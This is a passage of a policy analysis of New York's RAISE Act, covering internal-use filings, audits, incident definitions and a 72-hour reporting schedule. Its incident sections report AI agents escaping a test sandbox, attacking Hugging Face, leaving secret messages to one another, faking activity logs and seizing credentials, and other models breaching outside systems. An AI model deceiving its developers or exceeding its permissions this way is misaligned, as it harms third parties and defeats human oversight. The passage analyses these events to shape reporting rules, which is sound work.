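DIGIT is part of the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which has experience reading such documents. DFS already requires the financial companies it supervises to assess their cybersecurity risks, and in September 2026 it issued guidance on how to do so. According to WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Guidance On Risk Assessments* (2026), DFS had found common gaps, including incomplete inventories of assets, weak or inconsistent methods, and failures to account for new technology and for risks that interact.

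AI developers could easily make the same mistakes. A company might leave an experimental model off its list, or change its tests between quarters, making the results impossible to compare. It might also assess a model's access to code separately from the quality of its monitoring, even though the model helps maintain the monitoring software. The cybersecurity guidance created no new rules, but WilmerHale expects examiners to use it as their standard. DIGIT could publish similar guidance for internal-use summaries without waiting for legislators to amend the Act.

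### Who sees the summaries

Confidentiality should make companies more candid. DIGIT must limit access to authorised staff, and the Act exempts the summaries from New York's public-records law. The exemption refers to assessments under section 1421, while the duty to send summaries is in section 1422. This looks like a drafting error, and the intention to exempt the summaries seems clear, but a cautious developer might want DIGIT to confirm the exemption in writing.

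Outside researchers can't point out errors in summaries they never see, so catching those errors depends on DIGIT having enough capable readers. DIGIT is very new. In September 2026 Governor Hochul appointed Marc Gilman as deputy director for the RAISE Act, and WRFA described him as the office's first full-time hire, with more to follow.

DIGIT may pass summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could share such reports securely through an existing platform for financial regulation. Officials in New York, California and Illinois could then check whether a company had described the same internal use consistently to all three, and could divide the work of reading the reports.

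### A filing calendar for 2027

New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. In its guidance, DFS tells large developers to register by 1 January 2027, just over seven weeks later, and to file each internal-use summary within 30 days of the end of a calendar quarter (National Law Review, 2026). The calendar below is for an imaginary developer that begins using a new model internally on 1 April 2027 and releases it on 14 September.

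| Date | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| By 1 January 2027 | Registers, files its disclosure statement and has its framework on its website |
| 30 April | Files the summary for January to March |
| 30 July | Files the summary for April to June, the first to cover the new model's internal use |
| By 14 September | Publishes the transparency report on the new model |
| 30 October | Files the summary for July to September |
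| By the end of the year | Completes its first yearly framework review |
| 30 January 2028 | Files the summary for October to December |

The last two summaries are due on a Saturday and a Sunday, so a careful company would file on the Friday before each. A summary on 30 January 2027 for the last quarter of 2026 probably isn't needed, because the Act was not yet in force then, but it would be sensible to ask.

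DIGIT might first hear about the new model on 30 July, 120 days after staff began using it. At the current rate, the length of task that the best models can complete doubles in about that time. By 30 July, the company might already have moved on to a successor.

A developer can propose a different schedule, but it needs DIGIT's agreement. A good one would keep the quarterly filings and add a short notice whenever the company gives a new model access to sensitive systems. But the Act lets only the developer ask for a change, so DIGIT can't impose a faster schedule on a company that prefers the default.

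In California, the developer sets its own reasonable schedule for sending summaries and gives it to Cal OES in writing (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The simplest course would be to send a summary to all three states on New York's dates, for twelve filings a year. Illinois would have to agree if its own three-month deadlines fell on different days. California also requires developers to give a yearly notice of whistleblower rights to employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, and those employees must acknowledge it.

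The New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a privately held developer's disclosure statement to name everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of the company or has done so in the past five years. A publicly traded developer must name only holders of 50 per cent or more. Many listed companies have no such holder, so a developer that went public might no longer have to name anyone.

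A developer must renew before the two-year period ends if ownership of the model changes hands or if there is a material change in what it reported. A private company that raises money every year, and gains a new 5 per cent investor each time, would probably have to renew every year.

Filing late or leaving false information uncorrected can cost a company $1,000 a day after a hearing. Over a full year that is $365,000, or less than 0.1 per cent of revenue for any company that counts as large. The ban on operating a frontier model in New York without a current statement is a much stronger reason to file on time.

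### What laboratories already publish

Some of the voluntary documents go further than the law. Anthropic's risk reports cover models it uses only internally, and its 30-day deadline for analysing a significantly riskier internal model is faster than the state's schedule. If the imaginary developer had set itself the same deadline and decided on 1 April that its new model was significantly riskier, the public would have had an analysis by 1 May, three months before officials received their confidential summary.

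The risk reports also have to revisit past decisions about internal use, whereas a state summary could report only the outcome of an assessment. A company that already writes risk reports could base its quarterly summary on them and add back the details it removed from the public version.

A company can stop publishing voluntary reports whenever it wants. The statutory summary is slower and may contain less, but it is required of every large developer, including those that have never published anything about internal use.

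Comparing a company's public and confidential accounts could be useful. If a company told the public that a risk was very low but told DIGIT that it couldn't rule the risk out, an official would have good reason to ask about the difference. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk isn't limited to published documents, so it appears to cover the confidential summary too.

### Outside audits

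Developers themselves supply all the information described so far. From 2028, Illinois will also require each large developer to retain an independent auditor every year. The Paypers (2026), a news site for the payments industry, calls the auditors' reviews "independent safety compliance audits". In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the company followed its rules, which does not establish whether its models are safe.

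SB 1047 suggests how such an audit could work. The auditor would have followed the profession's best practices and produced a signed report on the company's steps to comply, any breaches the auditor found, and the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real authority. The company would then have published a redacted copy.

New York dropped its audit requirement and a requirement to show officials unredacted safety protocols. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the first version of the RAISE Act would have made developers show these to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division. The present Act requires developers to keep the unredacted text but doesn't say that officials may see it.

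The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 also provides for an external auditor, but the accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

The case for audits is that many important facts are easy to check from inside a company but almost impossible to check from outside. An auditor can find out whether the company ran a test before or after a decision, who has access to the model weights, and whether monitoring covers 95 per cent of activity or 60 per cent. The auditor doesn't need to judge how dangerous the model is to check these facts. Staff are also more likely to keep records if they know that somebody will ask for them.

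Audits would also make the quarterly summaries more trustworthy. In a month, an auditor could compare four summaries with the company's logs and tell DIGIT more than its staff could learn from the summaries alone.

One objection to outside audits is that too few people can do them. There are few large developers, so the shortage is mainly one of skill. Most people who understand frontier models well work for the developers, used to work for them or would like to, and few outside organisations test models. The shortage matters less for a compliance audit, because experienced auditors can read access logs and approval records with some technical help. It would matter a great deal if the law required auditors to judge whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon.

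Independence is harder to secure because the developer chooses and pays its auditor, who wants to be rehired. Auditors have so few possible clients that losing one could be ruinous, and an evaluation group that depends on developers for early access to their models could lose that access too. Legislators could require developers to change auditors every few years, or forbid auditors to sell them other services.

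A better solution might be for the state to choose the auditor and recover the cost from the developers. New York already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering the Act, so it has a way to collect the money.

The most serious objection is that audits could become a box-ticking exercise. If auditors judge a company against its own framework, a vague framework is the easiest to pass, so companies would learn to promise less over time. A developer that promises to "consider appropriate testing" will get a clean report almost whatever it does, while one that promises twelve named tests and completes eleven will have a published failure. Hochul made a related complaint about the first RAISE Act as a whole, saying in a memorandum quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

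This objection supports better standards more than it counts against auditing. Auditors could report on how specific a framework is and whether the company followed it, and a state could set minimum commitments that every company's framework must include. Without such a minimum, auditors will catch companies that break their commitments but not those that avoid making any. Anthropic's voluntary outside check has a similar limit because it covers procedures but not conclusions.

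New York is trying another approach with the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, which Hochul opened at Binghamton University in November 2026 with $55 million in donations and capital. Infobae reports that the centre will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review developers' frameworks. Because developers don't hire the centre, it avoids the main conflict of interest. Its staff could criticise a weak framework as well as report that a company broke it. However, the centre will probably need developers' cooperation to examine unreleased models.

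## How to decide whether an event must be reported

Reviews, summaries and audits are due on a schedule, but whenever an incident happens, the developer must decide whether the law requires a report. In 2026, AI agents from several developers broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests. California's reporting duty was already in force, but state officials concluded that it did not cover the best-known of these attacks.

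Under the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act, an event is a critical safety incident if it meets any one of four descriptions:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or copying them without permission, results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

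*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an article for the legal think tank LawAI, notes that California and Illinois define a reportable incident identically. California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery of the incident, according to the National Law Review, whereas New York's starts once the developer has facts that support a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A developer in New York therefore can't put off the decision until its investigation is complete.

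### Stolen weights, catastrophes and loss of control

The theft of a model's weights isn't reportable on its own, even though the thief can run the model on other computers without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. If a criminal group copies the weights in March and uses the model in September to help poison somebody, the developer has nothing to report until the poisoning. One injury is then enough, because the Act covers "bodily injury" without requiring it to be serious, but the developer would have to hear of the poisoning and connect it to the stolen model. It would probably learn this from the police, so its report would add little to what the authorities already knew.

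The clause on catastrophic risk depends on whether the risk has "materialized", which the Act doesn't define. Suppose a model gives expert help to a terrorist who releases a pathogen, and doctors contain the outbreak after three people fall seriously ill. On a strict reading, no catastrophic risk has materialized, because the law's threshold is more than 50 casualties. On a looser reading, it has, because the danger the law describes became real and hurt three people. The strict reading fits the wording better, and Arnold and Llerena seem to share it, but a developer would be unwise to rely on it while the number of cases is still rising.

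A cyberattack counts towards catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien for the think tank IAPS, mentions a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign of November 2025 that used Anthropic's Claude. The model carried out most of the operations, but people directed and oversaw them, so a similar campaign could cause $2 billion of damage without counting towards catastrophic risk.

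The Act doesn't define "loss of control" either, but some cases are fairly clear. If a patient is hurt by following a model's bad medical advice, nobody has lost control of the model. If an agent in a hospital's computer system keeps changing drug doses after staff order it to stop, the staff have lost control of it, and the event is reportable if even one patient is injured. If the same agent instead shuts down the hospital's billing system and costs the hospital $20 million, the event isn't reportable under this clause, which doesn't cover property damage.

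The harder cases involve an agent that exceeds its instructions but stops when somebody intervenes. Arnold and Llerena cite the researcher Stephen Casper, who asks how much time and effort it took to stop the harm or regain control. A developer could use that question to write a working definition of loss of control into its framework before an incident occurs. For instance, it could treat control as lost whenever a model keeps acting after an attempt to stop it, or runs somewhere the developer can't reach.

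### The attack on Hugging Face

Only the deception clause can apply when nobody has been hurt and the damage is small, so it matters most for events that a developer catches early. The clause's main test so far has been the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could hack, with their usual cyber safeguards reduced and the models confined to an isolated environment. According to Covino and colleagues, the models first tried to escape around 9 July, then got out and attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. Covino and colleagues call it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models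 compromising an uninvolved organisation's systems by themselves from start to finish.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, an investigation by METR found that around 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and that 700 of them joined the attack.

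Jonathan Snow, deputy director of Cal OES's Homeland Security Division, said at a hearing of the California Assembly's privacy committee on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't explain why this attack did not have to be reported.

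The first matter in dispute is whether the agents deceived OpenAI. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, public accounts didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions, and it was possible that they had simply used every available means to solve the task. METR's report, published in late August after Snow had spoken, found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local.

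Falsifying a log looks like a deceptive technique on almost any definition. OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to get a higher test score and that any effect on its monitoring was incidental. This seems weak, since a burglar disables an alarm on purpose even though the goal is to steal.

The clause also excludes deception in a test "designed to elicit this behavior", but only if the test is designed to elicit deceiving the developer to get round its controls. OpenAI had told the models to hack, but its test measured hacking on set tasks inside a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena also think that the attack arguably fell outside the exclusion. If the exclusion did cover it, a developer could avoid reporting almost anything that a model did during an evaluation. KQED, however, reads California's law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running.

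An earlier test shows where the exclusion might end. In April 2026, KQED reports, a researcher asked an early Mythos model from Anthropic to escape from a sealed-off environment and get in touch once it was out. The model did so, then also reached the wider internet. If it had deceived Anthropic along the way, the exclusion would probably cover only what the researcher had asked for.

The attack must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest element to satisfy. The attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage, far short of 50 deaths or a billion dollars. They add that autonomous hacking makes an agent's actions more consequential, but so do most improvements in AI models. OpenAI could also argue that its models were just as capable the day before the attack, so the attack itself did not increase the risk.

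The wording of the clause weakens this last argument, because an event can demonstrate a danger that already existed. The statutory list of ways a model can contribute to a catastrophe includes unsupervised cyberattacks and evading a developer's control, and OpenAI's agents did both. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board speaking only for himself, argues that the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover. The main differences were that the agents did not come to treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. Those differences are large, but the clause requires only a material increase in risk.

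The attack probably did meet the definition, mainly because of the falsified logs, although a court could easily disagree about the risk. Snow's view was reasonable given the facts public on 10 August, but it is harder to defend now.

A developer in this position under New York's law would have little reason not to file. The report needs to include only the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The state's public-records law doesn't apply to it. But a company that doubts whether the event qualifies must still explain why it does. DIGIT could solve this by letting developers mark a report as precautionary.

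### Three other definitions

New York's 2025 bill used a wider term, "safety incident". Besides actual critical harm, it covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, the theft or escape of model weights, unauthorised access to them, a critical failure of the developer's technical or administrative controls, and unauthorised use of a model. These other events didn't have to injure anybody, but they did have to provide evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. A developer could still have argued that an event wasn't evidence of increased risk, but the event wouldn't have had to involve deception, and the increase in risk wouldn't have had to be "material".

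California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, took a similar approach. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local he believes the vetoed bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences. An AI system's malfunction, or another incident involving it, must lead directly or indirectly to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to somebody's health;
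- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This also requires harm, but far less of it, since one death is enough and no one needs to have lost control of the model. The Code of Practice goes further and sets its signatories a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the Hugging Face attack, which doesn't prove that it had to. California officials were saying at the time that their law didn't require a report of the same event.

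OpenAI proposed a change to SB 53 on 21 August. The change would require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential data, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

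The proposal has two merits. It would apply before a model's release, and the word "could" means that nobody would have to wait for damage. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, welcomed its coverage of unreleased models because the idea that such models can be dangerous is still new to policymakers.

But the proposal is rather narrowly tailored to the events of the summer. A model that took over OpenAI's own servers would not count, because OpenAI isn't a third party. Nor would a model that crippled another company's systems without touching confidential information. The quoted passage also covers monitoring for such conduct but not reporting it, so legislators would have to add a duty to report.

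The table applies each definition to five cases, three of which need a short introduction. In July, Anthropic said that its Claude models had left their test environments and got into the systems of three outside organisations (Engadget). *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a much milder case, which Anthropic disclosed in October. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. The third case, from June, involved access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

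| Event | New York and California now | New York's 2025 bill | EU serious incident, with the Code of Practice | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Disputed; Cal OES says no | Probably | Probably; OpenAI notified the authorities | Yes |
| Access to an Australian Medicare portal, June 2026 | Only if somebody was hurt or a model deceived its developer | Only if it showed an increased risk of critical harm | Only if it did serious harm or was a serious security breach | Only if a model in training or testing got past security and put confidential data at risk |
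| Anthropic's three breaches, disclosed July 2026 | Probably not, unless the models deceived Anthropic | Probably | Possibly, as serious security breaches | Probably, if confidential data was at risk |
| Visa applications, May and August 2026 | No | Unlikely, given the low risk | No | No |
| Hypothetical theft of weights, with no injury | No | Probably | Yes, for signatories of the Code | No |

The theft of weights is the most worrying event in the table. If officials heard of a theft immediately, they could warn other developers about the weakness that allowed it and watch for misuse of the stolen model. But New York and California don't require developers to report it, and OpenAI's proposal wouldn't change that, because it deals with what models do to outsiders rather than with theft by outsiders.

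The answers for the Medicare portal are conditional because the definitions depend on details such as what data was exposed and whether a model hid its actions. A developer may not know these details in the first few days either.

### Counting only harm, or near misses too

A rule that requires reports only of events that caused harm is easy to understand and produces very few reports. Officials can read each one carefully, and companies don't spend time documenting events that caused no harm. There is also little to dispute, because it is usually clear whether somebody has died.

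The drawback of a high threshold is that it can produce no reports even in a year with many incidents. The governor's press release, which appears in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover the breaches that Anthropic and Meta disclosed, or an incident in May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. Arnold and Llerena object that when a law applies only to mass casualties or enormous damage, the reports mostly repeat what the government and public already know.

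They also object that the deception clause makes a developer work out whether an event shows increased risk before it knows whether to report it, even though one purpose of a report is to help people find that out.

As long as reporting is mostly voluntary, the most open companies also attract the most criticism. In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and that the other companies' silence didn't mean they had had none. Meta has since disclosed one too. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes that companies now decide how, when and what to report after such failures.

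Requiring developers to report near misses would give officials much more to learn from, but it could also produce more reports than they can review. Arnold and Llerena quote an earlier METR report that found models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest test tasks. If every such attempt counted as a near miss, developers would have to file reports very often.

The number of reports depends heavily on how a reportable event is defined. Suppose, for illustration, that ten developers each run a million agent tasks a month, and that in one task in 10,000 the agent does something it has no permission to do. That makes 12,000 events a year. If an official spends two hours on each, the work takes 24,000 hours a year, or about 13 full-time staff, and DIGIT has only just begun to hire. If the rule covers only events in which an agent gets into another organisation's system, and these are one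 in a hundred, the number falls to 120 a year, which two or three people could investigate properly.

The rule also has to specify what counts as one event. The Hugging Face attack could count as one incident, as 700 if each agent's participation is counted separately, or as more than 17,000 if each action is. The obvious answer is to group everything with the same cause into one report, provided that the report gives the totals.

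Like the internal-use summaries, a broad rule also gives companies an incentive not to look for problems, because closer monitoring finds more near misses that they would have to report. Arnold and Llerena suggest setting minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company can't avoid reports by skipping assessments. They also suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports.

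*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries, treats mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels as separate parts of a system. A law on frontier AI could use both, requiring individual reports for a short list of serious near misses and leaving the rest to a voluntary channel. Large developers could also give totals for lesser events in their quarterly summaries on internal use, which would show whether the numbers were rising.

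Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report theft of model weights and loss of control even when no harm results. They would also require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced biological or cyber capabilities, or expose safety or security failures. They argue that the current reports are so short that a wide definition adds little work. The narrow definition could still apply to more demanding disclosures.

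Covino and colleagues focus on models that companies use internally. They want standard rules for what an incident report on such a model must contain, who receives it and when, and they want state and federal agencies to have more capacity to check the reports they receive. They also suggest that Congress ask companies how often in the past year a model acted outside its authorised boundary, such as by escaping a test environment, obtaining credentials that nobody had issued to it, disabling monitoring or changing its own permissions. With little editing, these examples would make a good list of near misses, because an engineer can confirm each one from records without having to judge catastrophic risk.

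In their Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Ziosi and her co-authors say California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. They also list how to triage that information among the early choices that will shape the state's approach for years. A wider definition of an incident would bring in more reports, but it is useful only if somebody can pick out the ones that matter.

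### Proposals to widen the law

California has moved somewhat towards a wider definition. On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including hacks like those of the summer (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The resulting report recommends expanding incident reporting and cutting the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). The recommendations aren't binding and need legislators' approval (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

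If the new definition relies on the phrase "loss of control", it may repeat an old problem. Arnold and Llerena think that loss of control and deception should each be enough to require a report, but that neither should be necessary, because both are hard to prove. A company could say that it never lost control of an agent that it shut down within the hour, even if the agent had spent that hour in a bank's computer systems. A rule that listed unauthorised access to another organisation's systems as a reason to report would avoid this argument.

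At the federal level, according to Hoefer, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said in October, after the visa applications came to light, that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for laboratories to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials.

Under New York's law, DIGIT may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's own reporting rule if the federal requirements are at least substantially equivalent. A developer following the federal rules would still have to send DIGIT a copy of each report at the same time as it reports to the federal authorities. A federal process that covered only hacks would presumably not qualify, because it would omit most of the kinds of incident that New York's law covers.

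A House of Commons committee has listed the lack of mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses among ten critical weaknesses in Britain's safeguards, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

### Thresholds, examples and records

Until legislators change the definitions, developers have to apply the ones they have. Staff who discover an incident late at night need questions that they can answer quickly, and under New York's law these could run as follows:

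1. Does the event involve one of the company's own frontier models, including any that it uses only internally?
2. Is anybody in imminent danger? If so, the company must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if this is a critical safety incident, and it would be foolish to wait for a legal opinion.
3. Has anybody died or suffered an injury, and could stolen or altered weights or a loss of control have caused it?
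4. Could the number of deaths and serious injuries pass 50, or the damage pass $1 billion?
5. Did the model hide or falsify anything that the company relies on to control or monitor it?

If the answer to any of the last three questions is "possibly", the decision should go to a named senior person the same day. The fifth question deliberately leaves out catastrophic risk because engineers can check whether a log is accurate, but they are poorly placed to judge whether it demonstrates a materially increased risk of 50 deaths. They may also be reluctant to say so about their own project.

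Clear thresholds make these decisions faster and more consistent. "The model entered a system outside the company without permission" is a much better threshold than "the model behaved in a concerning way". But a clear threshold can still exclude events worth knowing about. The visa applications would fall below this one if the form was open to the public, even though the model submitted official documents by mistake. This is another reason to collect totals for less serious events.

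Worked examples can help clarify the words that a threshold can't replace. DIGIT could publish a dozen short cases, some based on the events of 2026, and say how it would classify each. If it said that falsifying a log to get a better test score counts as a deceptive technique, it would settle the main factual dispute about Hugging Face for the next company in OpenAI's position. Examples can show how DIGIT interprets the statutory definition, but they can't extend it.

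Examples also need updating. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have a narrow power to refine reporting rules, partly because some events will become less informative once everybody understands them. The RAISE Act contains a section on rulemaking. California legislators removed the Attorney General's power to adjust part of SB 53 by regulation, according to a State Assembly committee analysis.

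Thresholds and examples won't settle every case, so companies should also have to record the close calls. None of the three states' laws expressly requires this. A useful record would give the facts known at the time, which part of the definition was in doubt, the decision, who made it, and what new fact would change it. The last item is the most valuable. If a company decides on Monday that an attack isn't reportable because there is no sign of deception, and an engineer finds a falsified log on Thursday, she can see from the record that the decision has to be reopened.

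Companies may resist recording why they did not report an event, because the record would be useful to anyone who later took them to court. Their lawyers might advise staff to write as little as possible. A law could reduce this fear by treating an honest and reasonable decision not to report as a defence, provided that the company recorded it at the time. A company with no record would then be in a worse position than one that had recorded a reasonable decision that turned out to be wrong.

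A large developer can start recording every borderline decision without waiting for a new law. Its framework must already describe how it identifies critical safety incidents, so it could include a promise to keep these records. New York could then fine it for breaking that promise. From 2028, auditors in Illinois could sample the records, and if they saw those of several companies, they could tell whether one was dismissing events that another would report.

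## How to meet the 72-hour deadline

In New York, a developer has at most 72 hours to file a report after deciding that an event is reportable. It may have less time, because the deadline also depends on when the developer learned the facts.

### What starts the 72 hours

Under section 1422 of the RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's text, the 72 hours start either when a critical safety incident is determined to have occurred or when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred.

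A determination is easy to date because someone at the company makes it and can record the time. Reasonable belief can come much earlier. Suppose a hospital phones a developer at 10 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027. An agent running on the developer's model has kept changing drug doses after staff ordered it to stop, and a patient is now in intensive care. The developer wants to rule out a fault in the hospital's own software, and doing so takes three weeks.

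A detailed account from the hospital's staff is probably enough for a reasonable belief, so the report is due at 10 a.m. on Thursday 4 March, when the investigation has barely started. If only a determination started the 72 hours, the report would be due in late March, and the company could postpone it further by ordering more analysis. An anonymous online post making the same claim as the staff probably wouldn't be enough by itself, but it would be a good reason to check, and the 72 hours would begin once the check found some support.

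The safer reading of the Act is that the 72 hours run from whichever of the two starting points comes first. The Act joins them with "or", but if a company could use the later one, it could always wait for its own determination, and the reasonable-belief clause would be pointless. The reasonable-belief test also depends on the facts the company has learned, so a manager can't gain time by refusing to draw the obvious conclusion. The National Law Review therefore advises companies to assess the trigger while they investigate.

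Other deadlines are more lenient for a company that is still investigating. For cybersecurity incidents, DFS counts its 72 hours from when a company determines that one has occurred, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Data Breach Requirements Set Reporting Tone Nationally*. Morrison Foerster describes California's 15-day deadline for AI incidents as running from "discovering" the incident, so a company might be able to argue that it hasn't discovered an incident until it has confirmed one.

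New York counts the deadline in hours, so the time of day and the time zone in which staff record it both matter. The reporting section makes no exception for weekends or holidays. Some general rules on legal deadlines move a due date from Sunday to Monday, but they may not extend a 72-hour period, so it is safer to file a report due on Sunday morning by then.

### Whose knowledge counts

The Act refers to the "frontier developer" learning facts but doesn't specify who in the company must learn them. Courts generally treat what employees learn in the course of their work as known to their employer. A developer should therefore assume that an engineer's knowledge is enough to start the 72-hour period, even if she has never read the definition of a critical safety incident. If only the legal team's knowledge counted, a company could delay its reports by withholding information from its lawyers.

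It is harder to say when a company learns of an incident from an automated alert. If a monitoring system flags a falsified log at 2 a.m. and nobody opens the alert until 9 a.m., the company probably learned of the incident at 9. That argument is much weaker if nobody opens the alert for a month. A sensible internal rule would treat a serious alert as known after an hour, whether or not anybody has read it, because that also gives the company a reason to have someone on duty overnight.

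The deadline is hardest to meet when different people each know part of what happened. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack gives several examples. By late May 2026 an internal team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, which responders traced to a test of hacking ability. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

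On 5 July, another alert led responders to find that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal software service. The responders took the service offline that day, and the tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another.

The Act doesn't settle whether a company "learns" something when its staff collectively have all the facts but nobody has put them together. A court might well combine what they knew, particularly if the company's own procedures should have brought the facts to one person. If the takeover of the internal service had been reportable by itself, the report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the intrusion into Hugging Face began. The person preparing it might at least have questioned whether the tests should have resumed.

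The National Law Review recommends recording when the relevant facts became known, who assessed them and when the company made its decisions about reporting. The record of when the facts became known should give the earliest time any employee knew them. A company that counts the 72 hours from when its lawyers first heard about the incident may miss the deadline.

### From the first alert to the filing

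The schedule below is one workable way to divide the 72 hours. It starts at the first credible sign of an incident, which may be earlier than the legal starting point, and leaves a full day in reserve.

| Hours | Step | What staff need to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Detection | The engineer on call saves the alert, notes the time and phones the incident lead |
| 1 to 4 | Escalation | Safety, security and legal staff join, and one named person takes charge |
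| 1 to 8 | Containment | Engineers stop the model, cut off its access and preserve the logs |
| 8 to 24 | Decision | The responsible senior person compares the facts with the definition and records the answer |
| 24 to 36 | Drafting | An engineer and a lawyer write the report together |
| 36 to 44 | Sign-off | One authorised person, or a deputy, approves it |
| 44 to 48 | Filing | Staff submit the report and save the confirmation |
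| 48 to 72 | Reserve | Nothing, if all has gone well |

OpenAI's response in July suggests that the early steps can go this quickly. Its monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later, and by the next day the company had evidence linking its models to Hugging Face. That would have left most of the 72 hours to write a report of perhaps a page.

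Developers also can't delay containment while they decide about reporting. In the same few hours, between the alert and the first attempt to stop the tests, agents read 956 secrets from a store of access credentials and took control of more of OpenAI's computing systems.

Containment can also destroy evidence, because rebuilding a compromised machine may wipe the records needed to explain what happened. A company should preserve those records first. OpenAI preserved the storage when it took the compromised service offline on 5 July. A company also shouldn't delay the report until containment is complete, because the Act gives no extra time for ongoing incidents, and officials may be most useful during them.

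A company is most likely to lose a day deciding whether to report. Engineers wait for lawyers to interpret the definition, lawyers wait for engineers to establish the facts, and everyone waits for an executive who can't be reached. OpenAI has said it will set triggers for escalating an incident according to its severity, specify which teams must take part and clarify who may pause a system or coordinate notices to affected parties. A developer subject to New York's law should also specify who may file with DIGIT. That person needs a deputy, preferably in another time zone, and shouldn't need the chief executive's approval to file.

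The National Law Review suggests simulating an incident to test whether staff recognise a reportable event and contact the right people. The most informative drill would begin on a Saturday night with the incident lead on holiday. It should end with a completed draft report and a check that somebody on duty can log in to the reporting system. Smaller developers need this check too, because they must report incidents but don't have to register with DIGIT beforehand.

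### What goes into the report

The report contains only the four items in the left-hand column of the table below, and the statement describing the incident should be "short and plain". A developer doesn't have to give the cause, estimate the total damage or propose a remedy, so not knowing these things doesn't excuse a late report.

The table shows what OpenAI could have entered on the form on 20 July, and what it could have added later, if New York's law had been in force and had covered the Hugging Face attack.

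| Item | Initial report, 20 July | Later additions and corrections |
|---|---|---|
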